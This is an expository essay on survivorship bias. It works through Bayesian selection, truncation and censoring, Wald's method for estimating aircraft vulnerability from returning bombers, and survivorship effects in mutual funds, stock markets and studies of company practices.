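# Survivorship bias in learned prediction: what a learner cannot see because it did not survive it

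## How a filter on survival distorts what the data show

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the cases that passed a filter as typical of all the cases that were subject to it. The filter may be death, bankruptcy or breakage, or simply whether somebody recorded the case. People who study the remaining cases then draw conclusions about risk, skill or cause from a record that lacks the failures.

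Cicero, the Roman statesman and philosopher, tells an early story about survivorship bias. Diagoras, a Greek poet of the fifth century BC with a reputation for atheism, was visiting Samothrace when a friend showed him pictures of people who had survived dangerous storms at sea. The friend took them as proof that the gods answer prayer. Diagoras asked where the pictures of the shipwrecked were. In a second story, Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the crew told him they deserved it for taking such a man aboard. He pointed to other ships in the same distress and asked whether each of them was carrying a Diagoras too.

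The friend's mistake is harder to correct than the crew's, because the crew could see the other ships. The pictures are good evidence that some people prayed and survived. To find out whether prayer helped, we would also need to know how many people prayed and drowned, but those who drowned left no pictures. If every sailor prays in a storm, every survivor will have prayed, whether or not prayer helps.

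### The formula

Let X stand for whatever one wants to know about a case, for instance that a sailor prayed. Let S record the filter: S = 1 if the case passed it and entered the data, S = 0 if it did not. Then

P(X | S=1) = P(S=1 | X) × P(X) / P(S=1)

The bar means "given". P(X) is the share of all cases that have the feature X, which the analyst usually wants to know. P(X | S=1) is the share among survivors, which the analyst sees. P(S=1 | X) is the chance that a case with the feature passes the filter, and P(S=1) is the chance that a case passes regardless of its features.

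By Bayes' rule, a feature's share among survivors is its share among all cases multiplied by P(S=1 | X) / P(S=1), where X means having the feature and S=1 means surviving. This follows from counting: the share among survivors is the number of cases that have the feature and survive, divided by the number of all survivors. A feature that helps survival is therefore more common among survivors than among all cases, and one that hurts survival is less common.

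The filter causes no distortion when that ratio equals 1 for every value of X. Statisticians then call S independent of X, meaning that the chance of passing is the same whatever the feature's value. For example, a fire that burns a random half of an archive shrinks it without biasing what remains. Even a very severe filter can leave the data undistorted if the chance of passing is unrelated to what is being studied.

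The same holds for quantities such as size or income. Pavithradas and Rajesh (2026), in *How to detect a biased sample using the Rényi divergence measure?*, give the general form, which they trace to R. A. Fisher in 1934 and C. R. Rao in 1965. If f(x) is the distribution of a quantity among all cases, and w(x) is the weight with which a case of size x enters the sample, then the sample follows w(x)f(x)/E[w(X)], where E[w(X)] is the average weight. When w(x) is a probability of survival, that average is P(S=1). *On Weighted Distributions and Applications* (2020) recounts a difficulty Rao noted in his work on excavated skulls, which is that larger skulls are more likely to be damaged in burial or recovery. Small skulls are therefore over-represented among the unbroken ones, whose average capacity understates that of the original population.

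The survivors' average of X differs from the true average by Cov(X, S) / P(S=1), where S=1 marks survival and the covariance Cov(X, S) measures how far high values of X go together with survival. If a share p of cases survives, this difference is at most √((1−p)/p) standard deviations, which is a third of a standard deviation at 90% survival and three at 10%. Calculating this limit requires knowing p, which is often unknown.

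An analyst generally cannot tell from the survivors that a filter was at work without outside knowledge of what the unfiltered data should have looked like, because many different pairs of f and w produce the same sample. Pavithradas and Rajesh propose a test that compares "no weighting" with one weighting that the analyst specifies beforehand, such as a weight proportional to size. They calculate the test's thresholds by simulating one family of distributions, the Weibull.

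### Two routes

Suppose two routes lead over a mountain range. Route A injures 30% of travellers and kills none. Route B injures 10% and kills 20%. Every survivor comes back.

| Per 1,000 who set out | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurt | 700 | 700 |
| Injured | 300 | 100 |
| Dead | 0 | 200 |
| Return | 1,000 | 800 |
| Injured, as a share of those who return | 30% | 12.5% |

The last figure for route B comes from the formula. All the injured return, so P(S=1 | injured) = 1. The true injury rate is 0.10 and 0.80 of travellers return, which gives 1 × 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. Someone who asks returning travellers how they fared will hear of injuries more than twice as often from those who took route A, and will therefore choose route B, which kills one traveller in five.

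The filter makes route B look safer than it is because it removes every death. Since P(S=1 | dead) = 0, the share of deaths among the survivors is zero whether the route kills 2% of travellers or 90%. The filter also raises the route's observed injury rate from 10% to 12.5%, but correcting that figure alone would make the deadly route look even safer. When a filter removes only some cases of a given kind, an analyst can often correct for it by giving the remaining ones more weight. That is impossible here because no deaths remain in the data. Interviewing more people would not help either, since ten thousand returning travellers would give the same 12.5%, only more precisely.

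What would help is a single number from outside: how many people set out.

### Truncation and censoring

Suppose a gatekeeper at the foot of route B records every departure in a ledger, and 800 of the 1,000 travellers listed come home. The data on the other 200 are censored, meaning that we know they exist but not what happened to them. Some may have settled on the far side, so we can say only that between 0% and 20% of those who took the route died on it. Without the ledger, the data are truncated, meaning that the missing travellers leave no record at all. We then can't give such a range, because the 800 who came home could have come from 800 departures or from 8,000.

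*Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* (Shadi, Mirshekali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from electricity networks. An operator that has monitored its transformers since 1980 has data only on units that were still in service in that year. The absence of units that failed earlier is called truncation. When the operator replaces a monitored unit as a precaution, the record shows that the unit lasted until then but not when it would have failed, which is called censoring. *Estimation of reinforced urn processes under left-truncation and right-censoring* points out that a truncated case provides less information than a censored one, because the analyst observes nothing about it.

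Ignoring the two has opposite effects, at least in the common case of measuring how long things last. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 lifetimes with a true median of 25. They cut observation short at random times, which censored about 31% of the cases. Discarding those cases gave a median of about 22, because longer lifetimes are more likely to be censored. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gave 25.09. At each time of death, it calculates the fraction of people still under observation who survive, and it multiplies these fractions together. Censored people are included in the calculation until their observation ends.

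Next they made observation start late, again at random times, so that 42.4% of the people had died before their observation began. Analysing the rest as though they had been observed from the start now overestimated survival. This analysis counted people as "at risk" in the years before they were observed, but anyone who died in those years was missing from the data. The correction is to count each person as at risk only from the date their observation began.

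Truncation can sometimes be corrected, but only if we know when each surviving case came under observation and can assume that this date is unrelated to how long the case would last. A register of patients can meet both conditions, while the pictures at Samothrace meet neither.

### Hazard, likelihood, posterior, calibration

The hazard is the probability of being removed in the next step, given survival so far. On route B it is 0.2 per journey, so the chance of surviving ten journeys is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The hazard can also change over time. Shadi and colleagues describe the "bathtub curve" of much equipment, with many early failures from defects, then a long steady stretch, then a rise as parts wear out. An engineer who starts observing such equipment late misses the early failures.

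The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable it makes the observed evidence, and the posterior is the probability one gives the hypothesis after taking that evidence into account. Suppose a third route is either harmless or kills 20% of travellers per journey, and the two seem equally probable beforehand. The gatekeeper watches five people leave and sees all five return. The likelihood of "harmless" is 1 and that of "deadly" is 0.8⁵, about 0.33, so the gatekeeper's posterior for "deadly" falls from 50% to about 25%. An innkeeper who has no ledger talks to the first five people to come back. The innkeeper meets only survivors, so all five would be alive under either hypothesis, both likelihoods are 1, and the innkeeper's posterior stays at 50%. Both have seen the same five healthy travellers, but only the gatekeeper could have seen that someone failed to return. An innkeeper who left this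 filter out of the likelihood would wrongly lower the posterior to 25% as well.

A forecaster is calibrated over a group of cases if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen in that group. For example, about 60% of the events given a 60% chance should occur. The same forecast can be calibrated over one group and not another. If 10% of the people who set out on route B are injured, a forecaster who gives each of them a 10% chance of injury is calibrated over departures, but that forecast is too low for those who return.

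*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a commercial advertising platform. A model scored each advertisement by the probability that it was relevant to a search, further filters discarded some of the candidates, and the rest went to auction. Before filtering, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points in the two regions studied. Among the candidates that survived, the gap was about 8 points, although the model was the same. Almost all of the overall bias among survivors arose because, among candidates with similar scores, the filters kept ones that were less relevant than their scores implied.

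They also prove when a filter is harmless to a calibrated forecast: among cases with the same score, survival must be uncorrelated with the forecast's error. A filter that uses only the score and pure chance meets this condition, but one that uses further information about the outcome generally does not. Refitting the scores on the survivors removed 60% to 71% of the gap before the auction. The platform had an advantage over learners that cannot observe what was filtered out, because it could have any advertisement judged for relevance, whether or not a user ever saw it.

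### Three positions

How much a filter can hide depends a good deal on where the person or thing doing the learning stands.

An analyst may study others who survived, as the innkeeper does and as Abraham Wald did in his wartime study of damage on returning aircraft. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) calls Wald's study the canonical example. The filter acts on the data but not on the analyst, who can look for a ledger or use knowledge of how the filter works to infer what the missing cases must have been like.

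A learner may instead survive its own bad outcomes. Someone who walks route A repeatedly gets hurt on about three journeys in ten and remembers every outcome. Their estimate of the risk should therefore settle near the true rate, provided they keep walking. If they give up after one bad fall, they stop collecting evidence, and their own choice filters the data.

In the remaining position, a bad outcome removes the learner. Death on route B is a trap, a state that nobody leaves after entering it. If 1,000 people each attempt ten journeys there, about 107 will complete all ten. Those 107 will accurately remember being injured on roughly one journey in eight and dying on none. They can count the deaths of companions if they saw them, or infer the danger from how the cliffs look, but further experience will never add their own death to the record from which they learn.

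Such a traveller may not even know what to conclude from her own survival. Suppose she has walked the third route five times. She was there from the first departure and the journeys could have ended badly, so she could reason like the gatekeeper and lower her posterior probability that the route is deadly to 25%. But she could not have observed any other result, so she could also reason like the innkeeper and leave it at 50%.

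## Estimating what destroyed the missing aircraft from those that returned

Abraham Wald had an easier problem than the traveller, because he studied flights he had not been on and knew how many bombers the air force had sent out. The lost aircraft were therefore censored rather than truncated, meaning Wald could count them but could not see where or how often bullets had struck them.

Around 1943, the mathematician Abraham Wald wrote eight memoranda at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group on how to estimate an aircraft's vulnerability from the damage on aircraft that came back. Vulnerability here means the probability that a hit brings the aircraft down. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation serving the US Navy, reprinted the memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

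### How many hits it takes

The calculation needs the number of aircraft sent and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. In Wald's first example, 400 aircraft were sent and 380 returned, so 20 were lost. Of those that returned, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, 4 had three, 2 had four and 2 had five.

None of the 102 hits on the returning aircraft was fatal, but that would be true whatever the danger, as with the deaths on route B. To estimate the danger, Wald assumes that any aircraft that is not hit returns, so enemy fire explains every loss. He also assumes that an aircraft survives each hit with the same probability q, however many it has already taken. He ignores chance variation for now. He takes five as the most hits any aircraft received, because in a large enough fleet a few aircraft with six hits would have returned if any had been hit six times.

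Now imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark an aircraft without harming it. Let b_i be the share of all aircraft that would have come back with i marks. Real bullets land in the same places, but an aircraft due to receive i of them survives them all with probability q^i. If a_i is the share of all aircraft that actually returned with i hits, then

a_i = b_i × q^i, so b_i = a_i / q^i

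The shares b_i must add up to 1 over all aircraft, including the untouched ones. Untouched aircraft all return, so b_0 = a_0, and the rest must add up to 1 − a_0:

a_1/q + a_2/q² + … + a_n/q^n = 1 − a_0

Here n is the largest number of hits on any aircraft that returned. Everything in the equation except q is known. In the example a_0 is 0.80, and the other shares are 0.08, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005:

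0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The left side falls as q rises, so only one value between 0 and 1 can satisfy the equation. It is 0.851, which means that a hit brings down an aircraft about 15% of the time. Dividing each number of returning aircraft by q^i then gives the missing column of the ledger:

| Hits the aircraft was due to receive | Returned | All aircraft (estimated) | Lost (estimated) |
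|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 380 | 400 | 20 |

This is the remedy of giving the remaining cases more weight. An aircraft that returned with one hit stands for 1.18 aircraft, and one that returned with five stands for 2.24. Usually an analyst has to know the chance of passing the filter before calculating such weights, but Wald can work it out from the number lost because only one value of q makes the weighted fleet total 400.

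The mathematician Bill Casselman found the imaginary bullets hard to follow. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, a column for the American Mathematical Society, he reaches the same equation by counting backwards from the most heavily damaged aircraft. Two came home with five hits. If 85.1% of aircraft survive a fifth hit, then 2/0.851, or about 2.35, must have taken a fifth hit. Adding the 2 that came home with four hits gives 4.35 that survived a fourth, so 4.35/0.851, or about 5.1, must have taken a fourth. The same steps give 10.7 that took a third hit, 36.1 that took a second and 80.0 that took a first. This matches the data, since 320 of the 400 aircraft came home untouched, leaving 80 that were hit. Guessing q = 0.9 would have given 72 aircraft, and q = 0.8 would have given 90.

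These figures add up to 134 hits, of which 20 were fatal. Of the 114 non-fatal hits, 102 were on aircraft that returned, and the remaining 12 or so were on aircraft that a later hit brought down. First hits caused about 12 of the 20 losses.

Wald's second example shows that losses can rise without hits becoming deadlier. This fleet loses 20% of its aircraft, four times the share in the first example, but q is 0.87, almost the same as before. The losses are higher because there are more hits. Only 30% of the fleet returns untouched, compared with 80% in the first example.

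### Which part of the aircraft

Anyone deciding where to put armour also needs to know which hits are dangerous. For each part of the aircraft, let γ be the share of all hits that land there, δ the share of the hits on returning aircraft that an inspector finds there, and q(part) the chance of surviving a hit there. Then

δ = q(part) × γ / q

This is the formula for survivors from the previous section, with "the hit landed on this part" as the feature X. It can be rearranged to q(part) = q × δ/γ. A part that shows fewer hits than expected from its exposure is therefore more vulnerable than average.

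Wald illustrates it with another fleet, in which 359 of 400 aircraft return with 202 hits in total. He puts q at 0.850 (solving his equation gives about 0.847, which hardly changes the results). For γ he uses each part's share of the area exposed to enemy fire.

| Part | Share of area | Hits expected from area | Hits found | Chance that a hit is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 54 | 39 | 39% |
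| Fuselage | 34.6% | 70 | 78 | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 31 | 31 | 15% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 47 | 54 | 2% |

The fuselage has the most holes and is one of the safest places to take a hit. The popular rule of putting armour where the holes are fewest would also fail here, because it would pick the fuel system. The engines have more holes than the fuel system but are far more vulnerable, since they have 39 holes when 54 would be expected from their area. The fuel system's count matches its area, so hits there are as deadly as the average hit.

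A difference of a few hits can change these estimates a lot. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published a guide to the memoranda in 1984, *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability*. According to a summary by Mabry (2010) in *Aircraft Survivability*, they keep the same areas but use the fleet that lost 20 aircraft, with 18.6% of the hits on the engines and 17.7% on the fuel system. Wald's formula then gives an engine hit about a 41% chance of being fatal, much as before. The figure for the fuel system drops from 15% to 2%, because inspectors found about 18 hits there, compared with the 16 expected from its area.

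### What the returning aircraft cannot supply

The method depends on knowing how many aircraft were lost and where hits would fall across the whole fleet, and nobody can determine either from the surviving aircraft.

Wald shows why the second is necessary. Suppose an aircraft has two areas and every hit on the returning aircraft is in the first. The returning aircraft would look the same whether nothing ever hits the second area or every hit there is fatal. Wald suggests working out the exposure from the spread of the enemy's guns, or measuring it by firing dummy bullets at an aircraft and recording where they land.

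If we know what share of all hits each part takes, even a complete absence of hits to one part among the returning aircraft is evidence. The absence of deaths among route B's survivors was not, because we had no such expected number to compare it with. Suppose the fuel system takes 15.4% of all hits and the returning aircraft have none there. Then δ and q(part) are both 0, meaning every hit to the fuel system was fatal. A part with that exposure would have no hits by chance about 4% of the time in a sample of 20 hits, and almost never in a sample of 202. Geneticists reason the same way from gene variants that mutation should produce but living people lack.

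If the exposure is known, an analyst can learn a good deal without knowing how many aircraft were lost. The ratio δ/γ still ranks the parts by vulnerability. It also limits q, because the chance of surviving a hit to any part cannot exceed 100%. "Everything else" shows 1.16 times as many hits as its area predicts, so q cannot exceed 1/1.16, or about 0.865. At least 13% of all hits were therefore fatal, and at least 38% of hits to the engines. The second figure is close to the full estimate of 39% because one part of this aircraft is almost invulnerable. If every part were equally vulnerable, the hits on survivors would match the areas exactly, and the limit on q would be 1, which rules nothing out.

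Wald also considers the reverse case, in which the losses are known but the exposure is not. An analyst can then assume that engine hits, for example, caused every loss, and solve the equation using those hits alone. The result is a lower bound on an aircraft's chance of surviving an engine hit. This bound is useful only for parts that take many hits that aircraft often survive.

### When an assumption fails

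A second hit may well be more dangerous than the first, because the aircraft is already damaged. Wald therefore drops the assumption of a constant q and supposes only that each hit is no easier to survive than the one before. Under this assumption, an undamaged aircraft survives a hit at least 85% of the time. The data constrain survival of later hits much less. The chance of surviving three hits was 62% with a constant q but could now be as low as 52%. For five hits, it was 45% and could now be as low as 9%.

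That 9% comes from an extreme case that fits the records perfectly. In this case, the first four hits never do serious harm and all 20 lost aircraft went down on their fifth, so 22 aircraft took five hits and 2 of them came home. *Gone with the Planes* (2022) treats Wald's work as an example of partial identification, in which data only limit the answer to a range. Extra knowledge can narrow the range. For another invented fleet, Wald assumes that each hit cuts the chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%, which puts the chance of surviving three hits between 43% and 48%.

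The assumption that untouched aircraft always return is also doubtful, since some aircraft went down because of mechanical failure. Suppose 10 of the 20 missing aircraft in the first example went down this way without being hit. Then only 70 aircraft were hit instead of 80, and solving the equation again gives a q of about 0.92, so the estimated chance that a hit is fatal drops from 15% to about 8%. We would need a similar correction if ten aircraft had flown into fire so dense that nothing could survive it. No aircraft returned from that fire to be given extra weight, so the equation would wrongly attribute those ten losses to ordinary hits.

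The estimates for separate parts depend heavily on the share of hits each part is assumed to take, which the damage on returning aircraft does not show. Area is a fair guide to that share only if hits fall evenly, and the area an engine presents changes with the angle of attack. If engines really took 20% of all hits instead of 26.9%, the same 39 holes would imply that 18% of engine hits were fatal. If gunners aimed at the engines and put 35% of their hits there, the figure would be 53%.

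Chance adds further uncertainty. For a fleet of 500 that loses 25 aircraft, Wald calculates 95% confidence limits for q of 0.801 and 0.912, which put the chance that a hit is fatal between about 9% and 20%. This range is wide even if all the other assumptions are true.

### The armour and the diagram

In the version most people know, the air force shows Wald bombers with holes clustered on the fuselage and proposes to put armour there. Wald says to protect the engines instead, because the bombers hit in the engines did not come back. The air force takes his advice. Outlook India adds that Britain's Royal Air Force fitted the armour and that its losses fell.

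Casselman looked for the evidence and found very little. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group's research, published a memoir in 1980 that briefly mentions its work on aircraft vulnerability twice, without naming Wald either time. The only other evidence was the memoranda. After the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to a rejoinder that Wallis had published alongside the memoir, Casselman added a postscript calling his own indignation overblown.

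Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's rejoinder at length. Wallis recalls that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits on returning aircraft. He also writes that Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell uniformly over the aircraft, and built his methods on the resulting shortage of hits on the vulnerable parts of returning aircraft. Wallis directed the work, though he was writing nearly forty years later, and his account supports the central contrast in the story. He does not say there that Wald confronted anybody, or that anyone moved any armour.

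Casselman also writes, almost correctly, that Wald says nothing about what the military should do. The nearest Wald comes is in his last memorandum, which extends the method to different guns, using made-up records of a raid in which 634 aircraft attack and 32 are lost. The most dangerous hit is a 20-millimetre cannon shell in the engine, fatal 53% of the time, followed by a machine-gun bullet in the forward fuselage, where the pilots sit, at 19%. Wald remarks that such conclusions can serve as "guides for locating protective armor" and help to predict future losses, but he recommends no particular armour for any real aircraft. Doing so would have been rash even if the records had been genuine, because the 53% is based on seven holes where about twelve would be expected from the area, and the 19% on seven where eight would be expected.

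The method's later use is better documented. The cover note to the 1980 reprint of Wald's memoranda records that analysts applied it to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

The well-known picture of a bomber covered in red dots is not Wald's either. His memoranda contain equations and tables but no drawings of aircraft. A caption in War History Online's *Statistician Abraham Wald's Counterintuitive Insight Saved Lives* calls the pattern of dots hypothetical and credits the concept to Cameron Moll in 2005. Casselman found one website that presented such a picture as Wald's own sketch, and others that used a DC-3, a transport aircraft that rarely saw combat. The picture shows where the survivors were hit, but it omits what made the inference possible, which was how many aircraft were lost and where hits would have fallen on all the aircraft, lost or returned. Without that information, a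 reader can't tell whether the engines are bare because aircraft hit there were lost or because nobody hit the engines.

The papers we have contain no advice to the military on armour, but this is only weak evidence against the story that someone at the group gave it, because some of the group's papers were not saved and others may be lost. The memoranda were secret at first, as *Gone with the Planes* notes, and Wald died in an air crash in 1950 without writing an account of his war work. Around 1980 Wallis found a box of the group's papers while moving house and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. DePoy told Casselman that he read everything in it, judged most of it not worth preserving, and saved only Wald's package. Wallis himself had written a wartime note called *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which is a likely place for any advice on armour, but Casselman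 did not know whether a copy still existed.

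## Funds, stock markets, companies and patients that lasted long enough to be studied

Wald could count the lost aircraft but could not examine them. Researchers can often count and examine closed investment funds, because the funds remain in old directories and price records. They can then measure survivorship bias directly by comparing average returns with and without the closed funds.

### Closed mutual funds

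A mutual fund pools many people's savings and invests them, often in shares. When a fund does badly, its managers may liquidate it and return the money, or merge it into another fund. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) uses records of 2,071 American share funds that operated between 1962 and 1995. By the end of 1995, 725 had disappeared, mostly through mergers. These funds had earned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors.

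Many commercial databases leave out funds that no longer exist, since their customers want to choose among funds they can still buy. One product from the research firm Morningstar gave returns back to 1976, but only for funds that still existed when the data ended.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided survivorship bias by following all the funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what investors received. They measured performance by alpha, which is a fund's return above or below what its exposure to market risks would predict. In *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001), they restate the results as an average alpha of −0.13% a year for the funds that survived and −2.88% for those that did not. They estimate the bias at 0.9 percentage points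 a year, with a range of 0.4 to 1 depending on the length of the sample. The average fund's true alpha is about −0.7%, so a bias of 0.9 points can make it look positive.

Carhart and colleagues measured how survivorship bias changes with the length of the sample period. For a given length, they took every possible sample from their records and compared the average return of all funds with that of the funds still operating at the end.

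| Length of sample | Overstatement of yearly return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.85 |
| 20 years | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.06 |

These are overstatements per year, so their growth in the table is not just a small error adding up, but a result of how funds close. Suppose a fund gains or loses 10% each year with equal chance, and its managers close it after two losing years in a row. There are eight equally likely three-year histories, and a new fund survives in five of them. It gains in the second year in four of those five, for an average return of 6%, and in the third year in three, for an average of 2%. The true average is zero in both years. A sample of the third year alone therefore overstates returns by 2 points a year, while a sample of the second and third years overstates them by 4.

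The second year's result counted in two decisions about closure, and the third year's has counted in only one so far. If managers looked at each year separately, every result would count once and the bias would be the same for a sample of any length. Real funds usually close after several bad years, so the most recent returns have not yet counted in all the closure decisions they will affect. Longer samples have a smaller share of these recent returns, so the bias grows with length and levels off as older returns make up most of the sample. Carhart and colleagues note that the bias can shrink a little if the earliest years contain only young funds, but this hardly mattered in simulations matched to the American industry.

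Dead funds are hard to study even when a database lists them, because their returns may be missing. The database that Elton and colleagues checked in 2001 had "Survivor Bias Free" in its title and listed the dead funds, but it had no monthly returns for 51 of the 154 funds with less than $15 million in assets at the end of 1976. Of those 51 funds, 50 had merged or closed. A researcher who needed monthly returns would have seen 66 deaths among 281 funds instead of 125 among 342. The two alphas above give an average of −0.77% for the 281 funds and −1.13% for all 342, a bias of about 0.36 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the small dead funds did as badly as the large ones.

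Other estimates vary with the period and the method. Carhart (1997), an earlier paper also called *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, lists estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, from the fund company Dimensional, covers actively managed American share funds from 1991 to 2020. The median alpha was −0.84% among the 1,557 survivors and −1.44% with 2,545 dead funds included, a difference of 0.60 points. Stambaugh's *Inference about Survivors* gives biases of roughly 2 to 3 points for hedge funds, which are private and more lightly regulated.

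Adding closed funds back to the data can also make average returns look too low. Suppose funds again gain or lose 10% with equal chance, but now close after a losing first year, while the rest trade for a second. Survivors average 5% a year. If we include the closed funds, average each fund's yearly returns, and then average across funds, we get −2.5%, because half the records end right after a loss. Economists call this reverse survivorship bias. Averaging across all the funds open in each year, and then across years, gives the true average of zero. Carhart and colleagues mainly used this second method, though in their data both methods gave similar estimates of survivorship bias.

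An investor also cannot use the average bias to determine how much to mark down one particular survivor. Stambaugh argues that the usual correction is generally too severe for this purpose. It would be right if every fund, including those that failed, had the same expected return and we knew nothing about that return beforehand. If funds' prospects have nothing in common, the failures of other funds are no evidence about this one, and its own record may be the best guide even though survivors' records are too high on average.

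### Skill that the filter creates

Around 1990, several studies found that funds with good past returns tended to do well again, which suggested that some managers had lasting skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that studying only the surviving funds could create this pattern even if no manager had skill, as long as some funds took more risk than others.

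Imagine 100 cautious funds that gain or lose 5% each year with equal chance, and 100 bold funds that gain or lose 20%. Any fund that loses more than 10% in a year closes. After two years, all the cautious funds remain, along with about 25 bold ones that gained 20% both years. Among the survivors, these bold funds did best in each year. Someone with only the survivors' records would think the bold funds' managers were brilliant, but each fund has an even chance of losing 20% next year.

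Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, closely repeated the 1992 simulation with the same settings, which were based on estimates for real share portfolios. They simulated 600 funds with no skill and removed the worst-performing tenth each year for four years, leaving 393. When they split the survivors into better and worse halves by one year's performance, the better half also tended to do better the following year.

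When they then split the survivors into eight groups, funds in the bottom group went on to do better than those just above them, so a graph of later performance against earlier performance was J-shaped. A fund with a terrible year is probably a bold one, and bold funds that survive have high average returns. The shape of the graph can help distinguish false persistence from real persistence, because lasting differences in performance should produce a line that rises all the way. In the real funds that Hendricks and colleagues had studied earlier, the line rose almost without a break.

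The rule that determines which funds close also affects how persistent performance appears. If managers close a fund only after two losing years in a row, any survivor that lost money in one year must have made money in the next, so losers appear to bounce back. This false reversal counteracts false persistence. *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* reports simulations in which reversals appeared when survival depended on several years' returns, even though the funds differed in risk. When survival depended on a single year's return, false persistence appeared, but it was always smaller than the persistence found in the studies of real funds.

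Carhart and colleagues tested this on their own records. Each year they sorted the funds into ten groups by past returns and followed the groups for another year. When they included the dead funds, past winners stayed clearly ahead of past losers. The gap was smaller when they left out the funds that had died by 1995. Survivorship bias therefore hid some of the persistence in real funds, the opposite of what the 1992 paper had warned about. The persistence does not establish that managers were skilful, because differences in the kinds of shares the funds held, including shares that had recently risen, accounted for most of it.

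### Stock markets that stayed open

Whole stock markets can also disappear, through war, revolution or expropriation. This matters for a puzzle that the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott raised in 1985. American shares had earned 6.2 percentage points a year more than government bills, but under standard theory the reward for risk should have been no more than about 1 point.

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) argued in *Survival* that economists were studying a market because it had survived. Suppose share prices move at random and a market closes if they fall too low. The markets still open at the end are those whose prices stayed above the closing level. Their average return overstates what investors could have expected beforehand, especially when prices are volatile. An economist who looks only at these markets will find a reward for risk even if there was none. The overstatement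 is also larger in the early years, when a market that would survive still had to rise well above the closing level.

Survivorship bias in market returns can be large only if the chance of failure is unrealistically high. Suppose shares in 100 markets earn no more on average than bills, and investors lose everything when a market fails. If half the markets fail within a century, the other half must hold all the wealth, so each is worth on average twice what bills would have produced. That adds only 0.7% a year to the survivors' returns. If 90 fail, the survivors are worth on average ten times what bills would have produced, which adds 2.3% a year. To add 5% a year, more than 99% of markets would have to fail, and the share would be higher still if investors in failed markets kept anything. *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Li and Xu, 2002) derives a more general relationship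 between the chance of survival and the size of the bias, and reaches the same conclusion.

The historical record also suggests a modest effect. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes world share indexes that William Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion built to include failed markets. Markets that closed for good had fallen 27% in the year before they closed, but nobody recorded what the shares were worth afterwards. Goetzmann and Jorion assumed that failing markets lost half their value, and estimated that an index of surviving markets therefore overstated growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year.

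Studying only the United States makes a much bigger difference. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, compared share prices in 39 markets, with data going back to the 1920s. After inflation, American prices rose 4.3% a year between 1921 and 1996, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. Many of the other markets survived too, so an economist who studies only America has selected the best performer, which is a narrower filter than survival.

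Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2006), in *The Worldwide Equity Premium*, call this success bias and found a case within a single market. A widely used index of British shares for 1919 to 1935 consisted of 30 companies chosen from the largest in 1935, which nobody could have identified in 1919. Correcting the mistake reduced the average premium over bills for those years from 10.6% to 5.2%.

Dimson and colleagues also point out that Jorion and Goetzmann's comparison leaves out dividends, for lack of data. Dividends make up a large part of what shareholders earn, and they vary considerably between countries. Using full returns from 17 countries between 1900 and 2005, Dimson and colleagues put the world premium over bills at 4.7% a year. That is well above the 1% that theory allows, so survival and success do not remove the puzzle. Survivorship and success still affect this figure, since the sample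 leaves out many of the 36 stock markets active in 1900, and America's success gives the country a large weight in any world index.

Including more countries also changes estimates of risk. In *Stocks for the long run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022) used records from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019 to estimate a 12% chance that a diversified portfolio of shares held for 30 years will lose value after inflation.

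### Companies whose risks paid off

Managers often learn by studying other companies, and most of the companies they can study are still in business. Failed companies are therefore underrepresented in the sample. The organisational scholar Jerker Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that this undersampling can make a risky practice appear to improve performance when it has no effect on average, or even does harm.

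This happens for the same reason that bold funds looked skilful, and an example with normally distributed returns shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose companies that follow a cautious practice average a return of 0%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A bold practice lowers the average to −5% and raises the standard deviation to 20 points. Any company that loses more than 10% goes bankrupt.

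| | Cautious practice | Bold practice |
|---|---|---|
| True average return | 0% | −5% |
| Companies that go bankrupt | 2% | 40% |
| Average return among survivors | 0.3% | 7.9% |

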